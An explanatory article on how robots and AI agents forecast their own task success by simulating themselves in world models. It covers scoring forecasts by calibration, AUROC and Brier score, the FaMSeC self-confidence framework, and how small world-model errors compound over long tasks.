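# How agents forecast their own success by simulating themselves, and when the forecasts are wrong

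## What a simulated success forecast consists of and how it is scored

A simulated success forecast is an agent's estimate of its chance of completing a task, made by running its own decision procedure in a model of the world and counting how often it succeeds. Roboticists use such forecasts to decide whether to send a robot out. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, use the same calculation to judge a controller before trying it for real. Some agents built on language models now simulate the results of an action before taking it.

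Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a town to a customer's door. It has a map of the streets, kerbs and the roadworks it knows about. Before setting off, it simulates the trip 1,000 times by running its navigation program on the map, with random variation in traffic and wheel slip. Each run ends when the robot arrives or gets stuck. It arrives in 800 of the runs, so it reports an 80% chance of success. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, built a small software version of this robot. Their agent had to carry cargo across a 50-by-50 grid, past craters and dust zones, to one of three goals. It simulated the trips beforehand and headed for the goal where its computed confidence was highest.

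### The four parts

The navigation program is the robot's policy, meaning the rule or trained network by which an agent picks its next action from what it observes. One run of a policy from a starting state to an end is a rollout, whether it happens on the street or in a simulation. The map, together with the rules for how things move on it, is a world model: a program or learned network that predicts what the environment will do after each action. A success judge then decides whether a rollout counts as a success. It may be a line of code (is the robot within a metre of the door?), a person, or another model. The last part is an average:

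p̂ = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

Here n is the number of rollouts, each J is 1 if the judge counts that rollout as a success and 0 if not, and p̂ is the estimated success rate. In each rollout, the policy picks an action from the current observation, the world model produces the next observation, and the cycle repeats. This method is called Monte Carlo policy evaluation. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) give the same estimate for robot arms, with a video generator as the world model and GPT-4o as the judge.

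In the tests that *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) describes, three existing robot policies supplied the actions, and a world model, which is a network that generates video, supplied the camera frames. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model that can read images, judged success from frames 0, 20 and 40 of each rollout. Each pairing of a policy with a world model had 510 rollouts, with three from each of ten starting frames for each of 17 tasks.

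The policy in those tests was an exact copy, but it chose each action from generated frames, so a different world model could lead it to act differently. Some tests leave out this feedback loop. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026), which describes another video simulator, compared success rates by feeding the simulator fixed action sequences. This isolates the errors of the world model and the judge, but it can't detect when a smudge in a generated frame leads the policy to make a move it would never make on a real street.

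Forecasts by robots and language models tend to go wrong for different reasons. A robot can usually load its real policy into the simulator, so errors are more likely to come from the simulated world. In one condition, Conlon and colleagues moved the craters and dust zones at the tenth time step without informing the agent, to mimic a map that has suddenly gone out of date. The simulation was then wrong even though it used an exact copy of the agent's policy. A language model that imagines a task typically writes a description of what it would do, and the description may not match what it actually does, which is self-model error. The imagined world can also be wrong. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) found that two thirds of the targets its agent imagined were not there. A developer could instead run a real copy of a language-model agent in a software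 sandbox. As with the robot, the policy would then be accurate, but the simulated world might not be.

The judge's verdict depends on the standard someone chooses. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, consider an autonomous truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. An evaluator might require arrival within a certain time, no more than a certain fraction of doughnuts damaged, or few complaints from other road users. The same rollout can pass on the first standard and fail on the others. Even once the standard is settled, the judge has to check the right thing. In smart-home tests, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, found runs in which the agent's completion of the task, the state the system reported, the observable effect and the settled outcome did not match.

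A judge's mistakes also bias the forecast in a predictable way. A judge that passes 90% of successes and 10% of failures is about as accurate as the one in *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (91.4% on generated videos). On average, it will report 82% success when 90% of the simulated runs succeed, and 26% when 20% succeed. This makes good policies look worse than they are and bad ones look better, even if the world model adds no error.

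### Sampling error and bias

The robot's 80% comes from a finite number of runs whose outcomes depend partly on chance, so another 1,000 runs would give a slightly different figure. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). For 800 successes in 1,000 independent runs, it is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the underlying simulated success rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions, is then roughly 77.5% to 82.5%. The interval is much wider for small samples. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot policies, reports that when the success rate is near 50%, the interval extends about 30 points either way for ten runs and about 10 points either way for a hundred.

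Now suppose the map lacks a trench that workmen dug yesterday, and the robot's real success rate is 60%. The simulation overestimates it by 20 points, and this part of the error, the bias, does not depend on n. With 100,000 runs, the standard error shrinks to 0.13 points and the interval to 79.75–80.25%, but this is a precise estimate of how often the robot would arrive if there were no trench. The expected squared error of the forecast is the bias squared plus the standard error squared. At 1,000 runs that is 0.04 + 0.00016, so bias already makes up more than 99% of it. The extra 99,000 runs barely reduce the error, and they may do harm if an operator takes the narrow interval as a sign of quality.

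The interval should contain the policy's average success over the real situations it will meet. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) define the target this way in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They warn that bounds based on simulation alone can be biased, because today's policies are sensitive to small mismatches in lighting, texture and friction. Measuring that bias requires comparing simulated runs with real ones.

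The standard-error formula also assumes that runs are independent, but simulated runs often aren't. Thirty rollouts from the same parked position give less information about deliveries in general than thirty from different streets.

### Scores for a set of forecasts

One failed delivery doesn't refute a forecast of 80%, since a robot with a true 80% chance fails one time in five. Scoring requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Suppose the robot has attempted twenty deliveries. It forecast 90% for ten, and seven of those succeeded. It forecast 50% for the other ten, and three succeeded.

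Calibration is how closely forecast probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, tasks it forecasts at 70% succeed about 70% of the time. This robot is badly calibrated, because its forecasts are 20 points too high in both groups. Discrimination is the ability to give higher forecasts to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail, whatever the overall level of the forecasts. The robot has some discrimination, because the jobs it rated higher succeeded more often.

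Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the first property. The scorer sorts the forecasts into bins, finds the gap between the average forecast and the success frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. With gaps of 0.20 in both groups, the robot's ECE is 0.20. Comparing forecasts with outcomes bin by bin can be more informative than the ECE alone. *EGT* (2026), a system that forecasts whether a robot can follow a planned path, was too cautious in its lower bins and slightly too confident at the top, where it forecast certain success and 99.18% of the simulated runs succeeded.

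The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of pairs, each made up of one successful job and one failed job, in which the successful job had the higher forecast, with a tie counting as half. The robot's ten successes and ten failures make 100 pairs. The successful job has the higher forecast in 49 of them and ties in 42, so AUROC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1.0 means every success had a higher forecast than every failure.

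The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the job succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. Over the twenty jobs, the robot averages 0.25. It would get the same score by always forecasting 50%, its overall success rate.

| Forecasts for the same twenty jobs | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
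|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50%, as the robot gave them | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Each forecast lowered by 20 points | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 50% every time | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Lowering every forecast by 20 points removes the calibration error and does not change AUROC. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that any rescaling that keeps the forecasts in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged but can raise or lower the Brier score. The forecasts in the last row are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which deliveries to attempt.

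*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) sets out the decomposition behind these numbers, a method weather forecasters have used for decades. The Brier score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, where uncertainty is the score of a constant forecast at the overall success rate. For the robot that is 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.25, so its overconfidence cancels what it gained by telling easy jobs from hard ones. The paper also shows that looking at calibration alone can mislead. On a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, one method of adjusting image classifiers' probabilities cut the miscalibration term by more than 90%, while accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%.

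### Correlation between simulated and real rates

Robotics researchers often score simulators differently. They measure several policies' success rates in simulation and in reality, then report the Pearson correlation r between the two sets of rates. r ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the points, plotted as simulated rate against real rate, lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever its slope or intercept.

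Suppose three policies succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time in the real world, and 50%, 70% and 90% of the time in a simulator. The correlation is 1, but every forecast is 20 points too high. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a simulator for surgical robots, therefore also reports the mean bias error, which is the average of simulated rate minus real rate. Here it is 20 points. A simulator that gave 45%, 50% and 55% would also have a correlation of 1, but its mean bias error would be zero, because it overrates the worst policy by 15 points and underrates the best by the same amount. The size of the individual errors therefore needs reporting too.

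A world model can rank policies correctly and still overestimate how often they succeed. Quevedo and colleagues degraded a robot policy with three levels of random noise and ran each version in their video world model and in LIBERO, a conventional simulator used as the ground truth. The success rates were 9%, 6% and 0% in LIBERO, but 50%, 28% and 12% in the world model. The order is right, and the correlation across the three pairs is about 0.96. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) measured partial progress on real robots. Both world models made the tasks look easier than they were, but the paper still compared them by correlation and ranking.

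*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) makes a decent argument for scoring simulators this way. It puts preserving rankings and failure patterns above matching absolute success rates, because decisions depend on the rankings and failure patterns. That seems right for a laboratory choosing which of eight policies to develop further. But the delivery robot has one policy and has to decide whether to leave the depot, so it needs an accurate estimate of its absolute success rate, which a high r does not guarantee.

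### Computed forecasts and stated ones

A language-model agent can also state a probability when asked. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked coding agents for the chance that an agent built on the same model would fix a given fault in a program. The agent gave its estimate before any attempt, when it could read the code but not run or change it. The estimate involved no rollouts, no count of successes, and no world model that anyone could examine.

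A stated 72% and a simulated 72% look the same in a report and are scored the same way. But if the forecast was simulated, a sceptic can replay the 28% of runs that failed, correct the map, replace the judge, or work out the standard error. A stated forecast comes with only the number and any explanation the agent gives, which may have little to do with how the agent arrived at the number. Asking a hundred times and averaging the answers gives a precise estimate of what the model tends to answer, but it doesn't simulate the task.

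Stated and simulated forecasts can be hard to tell apart in practice. If an agent imagines one course of events in words and then gives a percentage, the forecast is still a stated one unless the percentage comes from counting outcomes over repeated runs. A forecast can also be computed without simulation. In *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020), a robot kept a success probability for each action it knew and multiplied the probabilities of the steps to forecast a new sequence. Seven steps at 90% each give 48%. This calculation uses past experience and no rollouts, and its accuracy depends on the assumption that one step's failure doesn't affect the next.

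An agent's stated probability of success may also have no effect on what it does next. In *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), the researchers collected the probability through a separate query, and it did not influence when the agent stopped or which tools it used. The agent could put its chances at 10% and still carry on with the task.

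## How robots turn simulated runs into a statement of confidence

An operator who has to approve or cancel a delivery needs something shorter than the results of 1,000 simulated trips. Between 2016 and 2024, researchers based mainly at the University of Colorado Boulder developed Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), a framework that lets a robot reduce its simulated runs to a phrase such as "good confidence". FaMSeC computes this "self-confidence" as a score, using quantities that the robot's planning software already produces. In an earlier system from 2015, experts had to set the values by hand for each situation (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022, *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*).

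### The five factors

The framework gives separate scores to different parts of the robot's decision-making.

| Factor | Question |
|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Did the software turn the user's wishes into the right task? |
| Model and data validity | Is the world model a good enough stand-in for the world? |
| Solver quality | Did the planner find a good policy for the modelled task? |
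| Outcome assessment | How good are the predicted results? |
| Past experience | How did earlier attempts at similar tasks turn out? |

Outcome assessment assumes the world model is accurate, so the model needs a separate check. Israelsen and colleagues imagine that high fuel prices lead the motorcycle gang in their doughnut example to stop chasing trucks and instead wait in ambush at spots that are hard to escape. If the truck's model still has the gang chasing trucks, its simulated deliveries go as well as before and the outcome score stays high. The change shows up only when someone compares the model's predictions with what happens on the road.

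A low outcome score can also mislead. Israelsen and colleagues ran the truck on one road network with a finished policy and again with one that the planner had not had time to finish. Every simulated run of the unfinished policy ended with a negative reward, which gave the lowest possible outcome score. The score was correct for that policy, but a supervisor who saw nothing else might have blamed the roads. A solver-quality score would help the supervisor trace the problem to the planner, because it compares the planner's simulated rewards with the rewards expected from a slower, trusted planner.

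A truck on its first trip through a new town has no experience to check its model against. Outcome assessment needs only the model, so the truck can compute it before leaving. It was also one of the easier factors to build. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir wrote in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024) that only outcome assessment and solver quality had full, validated implementations by then. Both factors assume that the world model is right.

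### From 100 runs to a label

The simplest full example is in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022). A simulated robot crosses a small grid to a goal. It loses 1 point per move, gains 100 for reaching the goal and loses 100 for driving into a crater, which ends the run. For each map, the robot simulates its policy 100 times and records each run's total reward. The user then sets a threshold for the lowest acceptable reward, which was always 0 in this study.

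The next step compares how far the runs land above the threshold with how far they fall below it. The upper partial moment, U, is the average amount by which runs exceed the threshold, with runs below it counting as zero. The lower partial moment, L, is the average shortfall, with runs above the threshold counting as zero. Israelsen and colleagues take the ratio U/L and convert it to a scale from −1 to 1, which in the simplest case gives:

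score = (U − L) / (U + L)

Suppose the 100 runs come out like this:

| Simulated result | Runs | Reward per run | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in 30 moves | 50 | +70 | 35 to U |
| Reaches the goal in 70 moves | 30 | +30 | 9 to U |
| Drives into a crater on the tenth move | 20 | −110 | 22 to L |

U is 44 and L is 22, so the ratio is 2 and the score is 22/66, or 0.33. Conlon and colleagues (2022) labeled scores below −0.75 "very bad", from there to −0.25 "bad", up to 0.25 "fair", up to 0.75 "good" and above that "very good". This robot would report "good" confidence in navigating to the goal.

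The robot reached the goal in 80% of its runs. Suppose the only safe route is a long detour, so that the 80 successful runs take 90 moves and earn 10 points each. U drops to 8, L is still 22, and the score is −0.47. The label is now "bad", although the simulated success rate hasn't changed. Raising the threshold can also change the label. If the user of the original map requires at least 40 points, U is 15 and L is 33, and the label for the same 100 runs is "bad".

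Israelsen and colleagues deliberately use "self-confidence" to mean something that is generally not the probability of success. They borrow the idea from engineering, where a designer's confidence in a structure depends on its safety margin. I wouldn't call this a flaw, but it means nobody can directly check whether a label like "good confidence" is calibrated, because there is no frequency of success it should match.

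The framework also has a version that only counts the runs on each side of the threshold. With 80 runs above it and 20 below, the ratio is 4 and the score is 0.6. In this version, a score of s always corresponds to a simulated success rate of (1 + s)/2, here 80%, which researchers can compare with real outcomes. Weighing runs by their margins also hides some differences that an operator might care about. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that a moderately positive score can come from likely small gains with a remote chance of a large loss, or from likely small losses with a remote chance of a large gain.

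### Outcomes other than reward

Dispatchers tend to think about packages delivered, craters hit or minutes taken rather than reward points. Generalized Outcome Assessment (GOA) therefore ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and the user chooses the lowest acceptable rank. Each simulated outcome counts for or against the robot according to how far above or below that rank it falls.

Suppose a robot breaks down in 20% of its simulated runs, arrives late in 10%, on time in 60% and early in 10%, and the dispatcher accepts on-time or early arrivals. On-time arrivals count once and early ones twice, for a total of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Late arrivals count once and breakdowns twice, for a total of 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The ratio of the first total to the second is 1.6, or 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the simulated chance of an acceptable delivery is 70%. The ranking makes the step from late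 to broken down the same size as the step from on time to early, which few dispatchers would agree with. A designer can widen the gap between late and broken down by adding ranks between them.

The examples here use the conversion from Israelsen and colleagues, which is also the better choice for rebuilding the method, because the formula printed in the 2024 paper appears to lack a logarithm. The printed formula can't give a score below 0.5, yet the robot in that paper reported "very bad confidence", a label used only for scores under 0.25.

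### Simulating again when the world looks wrong

A forecast made before the robot leaves the depot can go out of date during the trip. Repeating the simulations at every step would keep it current but takes a lot of computing. The event-triggered form of GOA, which Conlon and colleagues introduced in 2023, repeats them only when the robot observes something its model did not predict.

Before the trip, the robot simulates the task and stores the predicted distribution of a few observable quantities, such as the number of craters within sensor range, for each time step. During the trip, it computes a surprise index for each real observation. The index is the total predicted probability of all values less likely than the observed one, so a low index means a surprising observation.

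Suppose the stored prediction for step 12 is a 60% chance of two craters, 20% of one, 14% of three and 6% of four. If the robot sees three craters, only four was less likely, so the index is 0.06 and the robot carries on. If it sees six, which never happened in the simulations, the index is 0. This is below the trigger of 0.05, so the robot simulates the rest of the trip again from its current position, replaces the stored predictions and issues a new forecast. When it tracks several quantities, it uses the lowest index.

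For a normally distributed quantity, such as position, a trigger of 0.05 corresponds to an observation about two standard deviations from the predicted mean. Even a perfect model would set it off in roughly one check out of twenty. These false alarms don't harm the forecast, but they take time. In the 2024 follow-up, a check took 0.003 seconds and a new set of simulations took 46 seconds on average. Higher triggers kept the forecast closer to one that the robot recomputed at every step, but they required more computing.

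### The delivery experiment

Conlon and colleagues tested the 2023 algorithm on their 50-by-50 cargo grid. The agent chose its goal at random, by a single forecast at the start, or by the event-triggered forecast, and attempted 100 deliveries under each condition. When the map stayed accurate, the agent made significantly more deliveries with either kind of forecast than with random choice, with no difference between the two forecasts. When the obstacles moved at step 10, it made significantly more deliveries with the event-triggered forecast than with either of the other methods.

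The single forecast became outdated because it was based on the map at step 0. After step 10, craters might lie across the route to the chosen goal and another goal might have become easy to reach, but the agent couldn't change its choice in response to what it saw. The event-triggered agent could detect obstacles up to ten squares away, which gave it time to simulate again and turn towards a different goal before it hit anything.

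In a second experiment, the researchers added or removed obstacles at steps 10 and 30, with 100 runs for each order of events. The agent's confidence fell when the task became harder and rose when it became easier. This is useful, but a forecast can move in the right direction and still be badly wrong. For example, an agent whose confidence dropped from 90% to 60% while its real chance of success dropped from 50% to 10% would pass this test.

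The conditions also favored the method. The world model was a copy of the environment with the same rules of movement, and it lacked only the obstacles the agent did not yet know about, which the agent's sensors could detect. A real robot's model may also be wrong about how its wheels grip or how its motors respond, and adding a crater to the map does not correct those errors. Neither experiment compared the forecast confidence with the share of deliveries that succeeded.

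### Learned models and physical robots

A copy of the environment is available only if someone has already programmed one. In *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) replaced the copy with a neural network trained on recorded trajectories. The recordings contained random actions so that the same network could later work with any policy. From one starting observation, the network generated many possible continuations, and the researchers counted how many ended in success.

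They tested it on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and pushing a ball to a target with a jointed arm. Its average Brier scores were 0.145 and 0.088. A network that produced the same continuation every time scored 0.312 and 0.162, because it could only forecast 0% or 100%. When they added random disturbances to the pole task, that network scored 0.485, far worse than a constant forecast of 50%. A third network, which had randomness but no memory of earlier steps, scored 0.218 and 0.199.

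Acharya and colleagues also plotted forecast probabilities against observed frequencies for the ball task, and their network came closest to the line of perfect calibration. Its output could be a statement such as "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds", which is much easier to check than "good confidence". But the observed outcomes and the training data both came from simulators. The network also represented only the randomness in the data, not uncertainty from gaps in its training data, which the researchers say is a problem in situations unlike those in training.

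In the 2024 study, Conlon and colleagues found that the check for a bad model also worked on a real robot. They drove a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, across a 4-by-10-metre laboratory area and used a detailed simulator as its world model. They made 20 runs in each of three conditions. The surprise index averaged 0.91 when the model included the sandbags on the route, 0.60 when it left them out, and 0.26 when an unexpected cardboard box blocked the way.

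The study measured the forecast's accuracy in simulation by comparing the event-triggered forecast with one recomputed at every step. Both forecasts came from the same world model, so the comparison could miss an error in that model. In ten live demonstrations, the robot met a box and reported "very bad confidence", and a supervisor steered it around the box. The robot then reported "very good confidence" and drove on to the goal. Ten trips are too few to measure calibration, and because the supervisor helped, the pessimistic forecasts were never tested. None of the FaMSeC studies described here compares forecast probabilities with how often a physical robot succeeded, and correcting a forecast with real trials would also require that comparison.

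### What operators did with the statements

The evidence that the statements help people is stronger. In a study summarised by Israelsen and Ahmed, 255 online participants each decided 40 times whether to dispatch the doughnut truck. Successful deliveries earned points, captures by the gang lost many points and cancellations lost a few. Participants who saw the outcome score, the solver-quality score or both did considerably better than those who saw neither. Their trust in the truck rose less than their performance, and they took about as long to decide as participants who saw neither score.

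The 2022 study by Conlon and colleagues gave 155 participants more control. They could let the robot drive, steer it themselves or abort the mission. Some robots gave reports based on their simulations, others gave labels picked at random, and every participant also did some tasks without reports. Teams failed significantly less often with simulation-based reports than with none. They also aborted more often, so some of the avoided failures may have been missions that people gave up. Trust rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

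Participants tended to hand control to the robot when it reported high confidence and to take over when it reported low confidence, whether or not the report was accurate, so a bad forecast can do harm. The study itself may include bad forecasts, because some of the robots took a random action half the time, but the paper describes simulating only the intended policy. If the reports were made this way, those robots forecast the success of a policy they followed only half the time, which is a self-model error.

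More recent work gives people numbers as well as labels. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) took participants through 16 robot tasks and asked how useful they found estimated success rates and likely failures compared with real ones from similar tasks.

### Successors without a simulator

People who build world models still read FaMSeC, and *DreamLedger* (2026), on when to refuse a world model's predictions, cites it. But some recent work on robot confidence doesn't use simulated runs. Much of it concerns vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses the probability that such a model assigns to its chosen action to estimate whether the whole task will succeed. Over 500 trials per setting, it found that these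 estimates could improve towards the middle of a task and get worse again near the end.

*VLAConf* (2026) computes a score from the attempt so far and converts it to a probability of success, using a small model fitted to recorded successes and failures. Its tests include both real and simulated robot arms. The method requires no world model, and its forecast is tied to actual outcomes, unlike the FaMSeC label. However, someone has to collect the failures first, and the forecast depends on an attempt that is already under way. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) instead asks eight models to assess themselves before, during and after a task.

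## How small errors in a world model add up over a long task

Suppose the delivery robot needs 50 steps to reach the customer, and at each step it has a 2% chance of slipping off a kerb, which ends the delivery. In its world model, that chance is 1%. The rest of the model is accurate, and the success judge makes no mistakes. The robot must get through every step to succeed, so its real success rate is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The simulated rate is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. An error of one percentage point per step therefore makes the forecast about 24 points too high.

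The forecast can also be too low. If the real chance of a slip is 1% but the model uses 2%, the robot forecasts a 36% chance of success and succeeds 61% of the time. An operator who trusted that forecast might cancel deliveries that were worth attempting.

| Steps | Real success rate (2% slips) | Forecast (1% slips) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% | 1 point |
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 9 points |
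| 50 | 36% | 61% | 24 points |
| 100 | 13% | 37% | 23 points |
| 200 | 2% | 13% | 12 points |

The difference between the forecast and the real success rate peaks at about 25 percentage points near step 69, then narrows because both rates approach zero. But their ratio keeps growing, and at 200 steps the forecast is more than seven times the real rate.

This assumes that nobody tuned the navigation program in the simulator. A program tuned there might depend on the model's mistakes (model exploitation), which would add a further error.

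### The simulation lemma

An actual world model's errors vary from state to state, so the calculation is rarely this simple. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), puts an upper bound on the final error. It specifies how accurate each transition probability and reward in a model must be for the model to predict a policy's expected reward to within a chosen tolerance. As the task gets longer, the permitted error shrinks in inverse proportion to a fixed power of the task's length, not exponentially.

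Later researchers restated the lemma in a form that is easier to use. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it as:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

- V is the expected total reward when the policy starts from a given state in the real world, and V̂ is the same quantity in the model. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. It is 100 when γ = 0.99, and 100 is then also the largest possible total reward.
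- ε_R is the largest error in the model's expected reward for one step.
- ε_T is the largest error in the model's transitions. For each state, take the difference between the real and modelled probability of every possible next state and add up the sizes of these differences. ε_T is the highest total for any state. The robot's model has slipping 0.01 too low and staying upright 0.01 too high, so ε_T is 0.02.

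The proof looks at a single step. Let E be the largest error in total reward from any starting state. The reward for the step can be wrong by ε_R. The model also puts up to ε_T/2 of the probability on the wrong next states. The totals from two states can't differ by more than 1/(1 − γ), so this adds at most γε_T/(2(1 − γ)). Finally, the model's estimate from the next state onwards can itself be wrong by E, which counts γ times as much because it lies one step ahead. Together:

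E ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)) + γE

Moving γE to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma.

Doubling the effective horizon doubles the reward term and roughly quadruples the transition term. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes the transition term's growth as quadratic. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) calls it linear because it measures the term as a share of the largest possible total reward. That total also doubles with the horizon, so the share only doubles.

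A success forecast can never exceed 100%, so the linear version is the relevant one. Bian and Abate's *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) bounds the error in probabilities directly. If a model misplaces at most a fraction ε of the probability at each step, its forecast for any event over k steps is wrong by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is never more than kε. For the robot, with ε = 0.01 and k = 50, the limit is 39.5 points. The actual error is 24 points, but it would reach the limit if the real robot never slipped.

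Errors also stop accumulating once a run ends. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) uses this to show that the total error is at most ε times the expected number of steps. With a 2% slip chance, the robot takes about 32 of its 50 steps on average, so the limit falls to about 32 points.

### A tighter bound for long tasks

The older formula becomes vacuous on long tasks, meaning that it allows a larger error than could occur. In its proof, each step adds ε_T/2 of misplaced probability, as if none had been misplaced before. With the robot's model, the total after 200 steps is 200% of the probability.

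Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the real world and the model still have in common. After one step, they share at least 1 − ε_T/2. At least the same fraction of the shared part remains shared after the next step, so the overlap after t steps is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ. For the robot, that is 13% after 200 steps. Only the rest can be misplaced. Adding up the possible losses gives:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

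The table compares the two bounds for the robot's model, with ε_T = 0.02 and no error in the rewards.

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible total reward | Older bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The two bounds are nearly equal over a short horizon. At γ = 0.99, the older bound already rules out almost no errors, and at γ = 0.999 it allows an error ten times the largest possible reward.

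The second bound is the best that any formula using only these quantities can give, because Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches it. In their example, an agent in the real world earns a full reward at every step, while in the model it has a small chance at each step of falling into a state that gives no reward. The error is smaller in most cases. If the delivery robot earned one point for every step it began upright, its total at γ = 0.99 would be 33.6 in reality and 50.3 in the model. The error of 16.7 is about a third of what the tight bound allows. But at γ = 0.999 the tight bound allows an error of 91% of the maximum total, so limiting the model's error to one percentage point per step guarantees very little over a task that long.

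### Why average one-step accuracy can mislead

Developers usually test a model by having it predict one step at a time on recorded data and averaging the errors. The lemma instead uses the worst error in any state, which is hard to measure in practice, as Luo and colleagues note.

Suppose the robot never slips on pavement but has a 5% chance of slipping at each step on cobbles. The model is right about pavement but predicts a 1% chance on cobbles. If cobbles make up 1% of the recorded steps, the model's average error in slip chance is only 0.04 percentage points. But if the navigation program takes a short cut with 20 steps on cobbles, the forecast success rate is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, and the real rate is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The average error is small because whoever drove the robot during data collection mostly avoided cobbles.

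Luo and colleagues give a second version of the lemma that does use average error on the recorded data. It needs an additional term for how much the policy being tested differs from the one that collected the data, and better predictions on that data don't reduce this term.

A rollout can also leave the familiar states because of the model's own mistakes. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) shows this with a simple video game in which a spaceship shoots at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves from side to side. The model predicts the next image from the current one alone, so it can't predict which way a bullseye in the centre will move. It can predict everything else perfectly.

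The model with the lowest possible one-step error was useless for planning. Its first mistake about a bullseye produced an image that never occurs in the game. It had never trained on such an image, so its next prediction was worse, and within a few steps whole targets were likely to disappear from its predictions. Another model made the same one-step errors on real images but still gave reasonable predictions after a faulty one, a difference that can't be detected by measuring one-step error on real images.

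How far a rollout drifts depends on whether each step magnifies earlier errors. *Predictive but Not Plannable* gives the standard limit on the error after K steps:

ε₁(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴷ⁻¹)

Here ε₁ is the largest one-step error in the predicted state, and L is the largest factor by which the model can multiply the distance between two states in one step. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) uses this bound to argue that one-step accuracy controls planning only indirectly. Suppose the robot's predicted position is wrong by up to 1 millimetre per step. Over 50 steps, the total error is at most 1 centimetre if L is 0.9, 5 centimetres if L is 1, and 1.16 metres if L is 1.1.

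In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) found that the system being modeled had the strongest effect on how errors grew. They trained models on simple systems whose stability they could adjust. The prediction error settled at a steady level when disturbances in the system died out naturally, but it grew too fast to compute when disturbances grew. A robot balancing on one wheel is therefore likely to be harder to forecast than one that rolls to a halt, even if both models have the same one-step error.

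How fast errors grow also depends on the type of model. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared several world models. One that predicted each state only from the previous state had fairly low short-term error, but its error grew exponentially in long rollouts. The other models' errors changed less as the rollouts got longer.

Training a model on its own rollouts can help. Singh (2026) compared this with one-step training for a model of a four-legged robot in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*. On recordings the models had not seen, the one-step version was slightly better at predicting a single step over short stretches. After 368 steps, its error was 5.9 times that of the rollout-trained version, and on the two recordings where Singh checked, it did worse than always predicting the average state. The test covered one robot with one gait.

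Another approach is to predict many steps at once, without feeding predictions back in. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model list the changes caused by a whole sequence of actions, then used ordinary code to apply them. When they planted a false fact in the starting description, its effect faded over the sequence, whereas it persisted in a model that repeatedly read its own predictions. However, predicting many steps together is harder to learn, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that no current remedy eliminates compounding error.

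### Whether accumulation is to blame

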